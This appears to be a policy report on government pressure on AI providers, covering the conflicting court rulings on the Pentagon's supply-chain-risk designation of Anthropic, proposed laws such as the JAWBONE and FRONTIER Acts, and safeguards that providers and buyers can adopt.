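In the coercion cases, the plaintiffs wanted to show that a threat had changed what a company did. In its lawsuits, Anthropic instead claimed that officials had retaliated against it for protected speech, so it had to prove why the government acted. Two federal courts considered largely the same events and reached opposite conclusions a month apart.

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She relied first on the public posts that announced the punishment. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company". Both accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin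 took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, because the two sides' private emails had been respectful and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. She also thought that announcing the punishment on social media before officials had begun the formal process made little sense unless the government wanted to make an example of the company.

The Pentagon's written justification was thin, consisting mainly of a four-page memo by Emil Michael dated one business day after the posts. Officials had worked with Anthropic for two years without recording any concern about its supply chain. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided it instead.

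The justification also changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic explained that it couldn't access a model the Pentagon had installed, he wrote only about the risk from future updates.

Lin found the government's conduct inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security days before he declared it a danger. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos.

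The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin rejected this partly because Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years while officials praised the company and gave it security clearance. She also cited the government's argument in a brief that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract's terms, which she took as a concession that accepting the term wouldn't have saved the company.

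That last step is the weakest part of her reasoning. Hegseth's ultimatum implied that he wouldn't designate Anthropic if it accepted the term. The brief is better evidence that the government's explanation kept changing than it is of what Hegseth would have done.

The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that excluding the company had harmed it, but he found no causal connection between the speech and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his argument, which rests mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon responded by giving it a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his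 long essay in January, and excluded the company only after he refused the "all lawful uses" term.

Katsas gave little weight to the insults, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the executive acted lawfully. He noted that Hegseth's post also complained about the refusal itself and demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models. All three judges on the panel had already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the exclusion when they declined to suspend it in April, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

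### Which explanation fits better

Much of the evidence fits both explanations. Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and publicly criticised the government, and the punishment followed the next day. That timing is about equally likely under either explanation (a factor close to 1), so it doesn't help to distinguish them. A company that refused the same term in private, or one that criticised the Pentagon while accepting the term, would make a useful comparison, but neither is known to exist.

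The Pentagon's decision to keep negotiating can also be read in two ways. Katsas took it as a sign that officials didn't mind the criticism. Lin thought officials were making a public example of Anthropic while quietly trying to reach a deal.

Michael's memo is more useful because it lists his reasons for thinking the risk had grown. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on restrictive terms, had asked for a role in approving operations, had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and had questioned the military's use of Claude during an operation. Lin treated the dealings with the press as the main reason, which goes further than Michael's wording. But Michael did give them as a reason in writing, and assessors rarely get a document that direct. The memo is hard to reconcile with the view that criticism played no part.

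The refusal best explains why Hegseth acted when he did, since his deadline had arrived. Anger at public criticism better explains why the punishment went so far beyond the Pentagon's own systems. The refusal could have led to the exclusion while the criticism made the wider measures harsher. The two courts were also reviewing different measures, so their rulings conflict less than they appeared to in the headlines.

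| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the designation under § 3252 | The exclusion under the 2018 Act |
| Evidence | The Pentagon's file and sworn statements filed in the lawsuit | A record that included Anthropic's later objections and the Pentagon's decision in June to reject them |
| Burden of proof | Anthropic had to show that speech was a substantial motive, and the government then had to show it would have acted anyway | Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion |
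| Deference | Owed on national security, but even the maximum couldn't justify the designation without a concrete reason to suspect sabotage | Weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility |
| Late notice to Anthropic | Unconstitutional, because nothing was urgent enough to justify it | Justified by the need to act quickly |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. Lin required the government to show that it would have made the same decision without the criticism, not just that it could have. A court that leaves the burden with the company can rule for the government on the same mixed evidence.

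The government has more freedom to react to speech when it manages its own contracts than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this freedom didn't apply, because Trump and Hegseth had gone far beyond ending a contract. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient standard for contracts. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer wouldn't give a yes or no answer.

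Lin also distinguished an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above her, had upheld an order by Trump despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points. The order itself contained no retaliatory language and had a plausible security purpose. In Anthropic's case, the hostile language was in the posts that imposed the punishment. An assessor can draw the same distinction, because an insult in the document that orders a measure is better evidence of motive than one made elsewhere.

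Bloomberg reported that at the argument in May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth's judgment about supply risk. They had little past practice to go on, since Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of either of the two laws before the Anthropic case. Lin's critics think she deferred too little. AFPI argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses, though it agrees with her that invoking national security shouldn't end a court's review.

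The government had argued in early September that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", in a filing quoted in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The D.C. Circuit agreed. Bot Mutiny reports that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law but held that her decision didn't control its review of the broader one.

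### The dissent and the appeals

Judge Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic because she thought the 2018 Act didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary wrongly says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk. Anyone relying on that summary would think all three judges agreed on the central question about the statute.

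Henderson would have decided the case on the statute, so she did not address the First Amendment question. Two judges therefore supported the appeals court's finding about motive, and none opposed it. Henderson's role in the April order doesn't show how she would have voted on that finding, because the order came before full briefing and argument.

Anthropic's petition for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit, filed on 13 October, was still pending in mid-November, and no decision is known as of early December. Supporters including Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, have urged the court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Anthropic could also ask the Supreme Court to hear it.

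The government appealed Lin's preliminary order of March in the California case to the Ninth Circuit. In August that appeal was on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about the government's motive, two appeals courts will have attributed the same dispute to different causes, which would make Supreme Court review more likely. Until then, the exclusion from Pentagon procurement stands under one law, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures.

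### When a company gives in quietly

All of this evidence is available because Anthropic refused in public and then sued. The government had to file its records with the court, including the emails between Amodei and Michael and the memo that justified the designation. Anthropic didn't see the reasons for its designation until it went to court.

If Amodei had accepted the term on 26 February, the public would probably have learned only that the Pentagon and Anthropic had a new contract. Hegseth wouldn't have needed to write a post or sign a determination, and Anthropic would have had no reason to sue. A user who suspected that Anthropic had agreed under threat would have faced the obstacles in *Murthy*. A gag order could have hidden even the existence of a demand, but most companies that give in don't need one to stay quiet, because they have a commercial interest in describing the change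 as their own idea.

Court cases are a poor guide to how often government pressure works, because they mostly involve companies that resisted. A threat that succeeds completely usually leads to no lawsuit, so an assessor who finds no litigation over a provider has learned almost nothing about whether it has yielded.

Punishing one company can also change what others do. Lin observed that a public example works by deterring third parties, in this case other AI companies and defence contractors. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies warned that professional debate about the technology's risks would suffer. If one of those companies later dropped a limit on military use, it might be responding only to Hegseth's post about Anthropic, with no letter or phone call to disclose.

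Even Anthropic had earlier agreed quietly to drop most of its limits on military use. That concession takes up one sentence of Lin's 59-page order, and neither court had to decide whether Anthropic made it because it was persuaded, wanted the business or was afraid.

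## Choosing safeguards

A safeguard can make it harder for a company to change its assistant improperly, make the change easier to discover, or limit the harm if the company gives in to official pressure. No safeguard stops officials from applying that pressure. An assessor should start with the harm that matters most, because a safeguard against one harm may do nothing about another. Published system prompts, for example, could not have kept Fable online in June.

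| Safeguard | Main effect | Who must adopt it | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules and system prompts | Reveals changes to them | Provider | Very little money, but people can study them for loopholes | Staff change a filter or the weights instead |
| Dated change log | Reveals who changed what, and when | Provider | Staff time | Staff leave out an entry or give a false reason |
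| Several approvals | Prevents changes by one person | Provider | Slower changes | All the approvers obey the same boss |
| Register of government requests | Reveals demands | Provider | Officials may resent it | Gag orders, or calls that nobody writes down |
| Outside audits | Reveals changes and missing records | Provider, or lawmakers | Fees, and access to trade secrets | The auditor depends on the provider or the government |
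| Right to sue over threats | Deters threats | Lawmakers | Lawsuits, and more cautious officials | Victims never learn of the threat |
| Whistleblower protection | Reveals hidden demands | Lawmakers | Some leaks of legitimate secrets | Few employees know, and they stay silent |
| Time limits on gag orders | Reveals old demands | Lawmakers | Some suspects learn of an investigation | Judges renew the orders routinely |
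| Written criteria for restricting a model | Limits arbitrary orders | Lawmakers | Slower action in an emergency | Officials rely on a different law |
| Second supplier | Limits the harm from losing one | Buyer | A second contract and regular practice | One government can press both |
| Self-run open-weight model | Limits cut-offs and data demands | Buyer | Chips and engineers | The weights already contain a slant |
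| National model | Limits foreign leverage | National government | Very high | The national government gains leverage |

### What providers can do

Publishing behaviour rules and system prompts takes little work because the documents already exist. One weakness is that officials can also read them and complain about particular lines. A bigger one is that a provider can change another part of the assistant without changing the published text.

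A dated log of changes is a useful safeguard if it covers every part of the assistant. For each change, it should record who asked for it, who approved it, the reason, and any recent contact with officials about the subject. Most of the log is confidential, but the provider can publish a hash of each day's entries to show later that nobody rewrote them. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and altering one letter of the text produces a completely different code. An auditor can recompute the hash a year later and compare it with the published one. This won't reveal changes that were never logged, so the auditor also has to check the log against the prompts, filters and weights that the provider actually used.

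Requiring several people to approve politically sensitive changes works only if they can disagree. Suppose each of three approvers has a 30 percent chance of letting an improper change through. If they decide independently, the chance that all three do so is 2.7 percent. If they all follow the chief executive, it is still 30 percent. At least one approver should therefore be someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as an independent director. The rule also needs an exception for emergencies, such as an assistant praising Hitler, in which one person could make the urgent change and the others could review it within a day.

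A register of government requests should include phone calls and informal complaints as well as legal orders. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose requests that affect answers at any stage, from training to use. It also wants them to tell users when a legal restriction or informal pressure has shaped an answer, and which country was responsible. A similar practice has worked on social media, where Meta followed the board's advice in 2024 to tell users when it had removed a post because of a government request.

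Outside auditors can check all these records, but they need access to the restricted versions of the assistant and to staff who deal with officials. A provider that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one who asks awkward questions, though appointing auditors for a fixed term of several years would make this harder.

The next table shows what four large American providers are publicly known to do. Practices change, so an assessor should confirm each entry with the company.

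| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rules | Detailed public rules | Public constitution | Short guidelines for the Gemini app | No comparable document known |
| System prompts | Not routinely published | Published for its own apps | Not routinely published | Published since May 2025, perhaps incompletely |
| Dated log | Summaries of model updates | Dated versions of its prompts | Notes on app updates | Edit history of its published prompts |
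| Several approvals for political changes | No public rule known | No public rule known | No public rule known | Promised tighter review of prompts in 2025 |
| Register of government requests | Counts of demands for user data | Counts of demands for user data | Counts that combine its services | None known for Grok |
| Outside audits of political answers | None known, but it publishes its own test results | Working with three outside groups | None known | None known |

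None of the four companies is known to publish a list of the requests it receives to change its assistant's answers. Industry transparency may also be getting worse. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on how language models handle politics, cites a December 2025 index that showed meaningful declines.

Publicity can help a company refuse an official's request to change its assistant. If an executive can truthfully tell the official that both the request and the change will be made public, the executive has a reason to say no that doesn't sound like defiance. However, publicity won't deter an official who is proud of the demand.

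### The JAWBONE Act

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the *Justice Against Weaponized Bureaucratic Overreach to Networked Expression Act* (2026), or JAWBONE Act, on 11 June. It would ban federal agencies and officials from coercing broadcasters, online services and AI providers into changing lawful speech.

For AI, the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) covers pressure to add, alter or remove information that a system generates, or to limit people's use of the system. Under the Act, coercion includes taking hostile action, threatening it or implying that it might follow. Calvert (2026) notes in *The JAWBONE Act* that a victim could win even if the attempted coercion failed.

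Anyone harmed could sue for compensation, legal costs and a court order, but not for punitive damages. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. If the government asked a judge to dismiss the case, the judge could first allow 30 days of limited evidence-gathering, and up to 30 more for good reason. This could help users get the internal records they need after *Murthy*. But Congress can't waive the constitutional requirement that plaintiffs have a personal stake, so someone who received one slanted answer might still lose.

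The bill would also require agencies to report, at least every 120 days, what their officials had told providers about speech on their services, including in phone calls. A public website would summarise each communication and identify any request to change content. Providers could file complaints there, and each agency's inspector general would audit its reporting every two years. An assessor could then compare the government's list with the provider's own register, and start by asking about any request that appears in only one of them.

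The system depends partly on officials reporting themselves, but an official who has made an improper threat has little reason to report it, and a provider that quietly gave in has little reason to complain.

The bill would also miss much of the pressure that AI companies have faced. It wouldn't cover Attorney General Bailey's letters, because he was a state official, and it might not cover a demand from a senator, because it doesn't mention members of Congress. It would still allow an agency to give instructions about its own use of an assistant, which probably includes the Pentagon's "any lawful use" demand. The exception for enforcing the law would probably cover the June export order, unless a court found that the order violated the First Amendment. The bill best fits cases in which a federal regulator privately threatens a provider over its assistant's answers about the president.

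The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill 18 to 10 on 16 September, with three Democrats joining the Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). The committee narrowed the exception for investigations and enforcement to federal law. As of early December, the full Senate is not known to have voted on the bill, which will lapse if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January.

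### Whether disclosure would hamper security warnings

Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, worries that the bill could stop officials from giving useful warnings. Her example is an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. She argues that because there are no federal standards for AI, the exception for enforcing the law wouldn't apply and the employee could be sued. Cruz disagreed but promised to work with her on how the bill applies to AI.

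Publishing such requests could also do harm. Criminals might learn that a particular hacking method works from a notice that officials had asked a company to block it. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, explains that companies have shared information about cyber threats partly because a 2015 law protected it from public-records requests. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes confidentiality as an open question for companies considering whether to join the government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse.

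The reply to Cantwell is that the bill bans coercion, while her employee only made a request. Courts would have to consider whether the official gave useful facts or made clear that the message had no legal force. Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026) describes how an Illinois sheriff, Thomas Dart, wrote to credit card companies on official letterhead, demanding that they stop serving the classified-advertising site Backpage. A strategy memo by his staff had suggested "reminders" that the companies might face prosecution or heavy fines. An appeals court judge readily recognised the letter as a threat. An engineer who reports a dangerous answer and offers to help fix it makes no such threat.

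The bill also deals with most of the risk from publication. It excludes classified information and lets officials redact whatever public-records law would protect, as long as they cite the exemption. They must restore the text when the exemption no longer applies. The bill covers only what officials tell companies, so a company's own report of a security flaw wouldn't have to appear.

This answers the objection to disclosure better than the objection to lawsuits. A nervous official may decide not to call rather than rely on a court's list of factors. Congress could reduce that risk by expressly protecting specific, factual warnings that carry no threat. Officials could, however, use redaction to hide improper demands. The bill guards against that by giving the complete record to the senior Republican and Democrat on one committee in each chamber.

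### Whistleblowers and gag orders

An employee may be the only person outside a small group of executives who knows that a company gave in to government pressure. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to stop AI companies from punishing staff who report certain problems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes allegations that companies use severance and confidentiality agreements that discourage such reports. The bill went to a Senate committee the day Grassley introduced it, and LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists no later action.

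The bill may not protect the employee who matters most here, one who reveals that the company made its assistant kinder to the president. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the bill covers reports of broken federal rules and of substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. This employee might be reporting neither. Lawmakers could fix this by also covering reports of undisclosed government requests. They should also let employees take classified matters to an inspector general or a congressional committee, so that employees don't have to leak secrets to be protected.

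Employees of publicly traded companies may already have some protection if they report that the company misled investors. That could now help staff at Anthropic, but only if the hidden demand mattered to shareholders.

Gag orders need an end date because a provider can't warn users while one is in force. The Stored Communications Act lets a judge choose how long a gag lasts. Congress could instead set a limit of, say, 90 days and require fresh evidence for each renewal. A long investigation could still stay secret, but prosecutors would have to keep explaining why. The limit would do little if judges approved every renewal without looking closely.

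### Written criteria for restricting a model

After the June export order, many AI and security experts asked what made Anthropic's models uniquely risky, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). A law with written criteria would have made officials answer that question at the time.

The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group in the House introduced in July, would come close. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a risk that the model would contribute materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident involving a listed danger, such as help with a cyberweapon that is "not otherwise publicly available".

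A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a fast hearing where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

These rules might have changed what happened in June. If other models could reproduce Amazon's result, as Anthropic said, officials would have struggled to argue that the help was unavailable elsewhere. The time limit alone would have made no difference, because the Fable shutdown lasted only 18 days.

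The bill would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials might give a different reason, such as foreign military use, and rely on export law. The Cato Institute, commenting on an earlier draft, urged Congress to limit all the emergency powers officials could use against AI companies.

The bill also requires outside audits. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, auditors would check whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks, while licensed organisations would judge whether the very largest developers' safety practices are good enough. Neither review concerns political slant. Because the government would license those organisations, an official could also pressure a provider through them. Cato wanted the earlier draft to require neutral standards on content for this reason.

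*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act leaves out the earlier draft's whistleblower protections and that the official who would run the system could be dismissed at will. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as still before a House committee. A competing proposal would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security instead, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

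### How buyers can exchange one government's leverage for another's

A buyer can depend less on one company by adding a second supplier. This would have helped in June, when the order did not cover OpenAI's models, but it would help much less if the US government restricted foreign access to every leading American model. A supplier based outside the United States reduces that risk, but it is subject to its own government and may rent computing power from an American cloud company.

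An open-weight model gives the buyer more control, because nobody can withdraw or secretly update the downloaded weights and conversations can stay on the buyer's own servers. But many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which develop their public assistants under Beijing's content rules. A buyer in Warsaw who runs one of these models is at little risk from a Chinese order to shut it down, but may still get evasive answers about Taiwan because that behavior was trained into the weights.

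Further training can remove some refusals, though it may not restore facts that the developer left out. The buyer also depends on China for the next version. If Beijing told its companies to stop releasing weights, the old model would keep working but would gradually fall behind newer ones.

The buyer also needs chips, and most of the best ones for AI are American designs. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including Poland and Switzerland. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. A similar rule in the future could stop a buyer from expanding, but it wouldn't switch off chips the buyer already owned. A European organisation that runs a Chinese model on American chips can therefore be exposed to both governments, though neither could end the service overnight.

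A national model can protect a country's language and keep public services running during a dispute with another country. It may still use foreign chips, and developers often build such models by fine-tuning a foreign one. The ministry that pays for the model also gains leverage over its answers. A tax office might reasonably accept that leverage, but a newspaper investigating the ministry should not. An independent board, funding fixed for several years, and published tests would reduce the danger of ministry interference, as they do for public broadcasters.

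### A broadcaster with a limited budget

Suppose a European public broadcaster uses one American AI assistant to translate, summarise documents and answer the public's questions about the news. It has €150,000 a year to spend on protecting itself against three things it fears, which are losing the assistant suddenly, publishing slanted answers without noticing, and exposing its journalists' sources. All figures in this example are invented.

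| Option | Yearly cost | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier, ready at all times | €120,000 | Losing one supplier | Slanted answers and confidential documents |
| Self-run open-weight model for all work | €285,000 | Cut-offs, and data demands on a supplier | Slant in the weights, and possibly weaker answers |
| Monthly audits | €36,000 | Slant that nobody notices | Cut-offs and confidential documents |

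Running everything on an open-weight model is too expensive. Renting eight chips at €2.50 an hour each costs about €175,000 a year, and an engineer costs another €110,000.

The second supplier is affordable but poor value. Suppose the broadcaster estimates a 5 percent chance each year of an 18-day cut-off like Fable's, and each day of disruption would cost €20,000. A supplier that could take over after one day would save €340,000 if the cut-off happened. At 5 percent, the expected saving is €17,000 a year, far less than the €120,000 the supplier costs.

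For €12,000, the broadcaster could instead sign a contract with no minimum spending and practise switching twice a year. Switching would then take four days, which would save €280,000 in a cut-off, or an expected €14,000 a year. Being ready at all times would cost €108,000 more and shorten the switch by only three days.

Audits should come first, because the broadcaster's reputation depends on accuracy and a slant could otherwise continue for months. The €36,000 pays for an analyst one day a week, help from a statistician, human graders and about 400 test questions a month. That is enough to detect a change of roughly ten percentage points in one overall measure, but not a small change on a single topic. The broadcaster should decide beforehand what it will do if it finds a change. It might ask the provider for an explanation within a week, take political questions off the public service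 in the meantime, and switch suppliers if the answer is unsatisfactory, a threat that the standby contract makes believable.

Neither measure protects sources, so for confidential documents the broadcaster can run a smaller open-weight model on one €15,000 computer. This costs €27,000 a year, including a fifth of an engineer's time and the price of the computer spread over three years. A Chinese model may be fine for transcribing interviews, but journalists shouldn't rely on it to summarise documents about Chinese politics.

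The three measures together cost €75,000, half the budget. Much of the rest could pay for an editor to check the public service's answers for errors, whether they come from a government, the provider or the model itself.

The best choice would change if the broadcaster's own government became the main threat. If a minister offered the broadcaster a free national model while threatening to cut its funding, accepting the model would save money but give the minister a second way to influence what the broadcaster tells the public. The broadcaster would do better to keep paying for the American assistant and use the national model only for work that its staff can easily check, such as subtitles.
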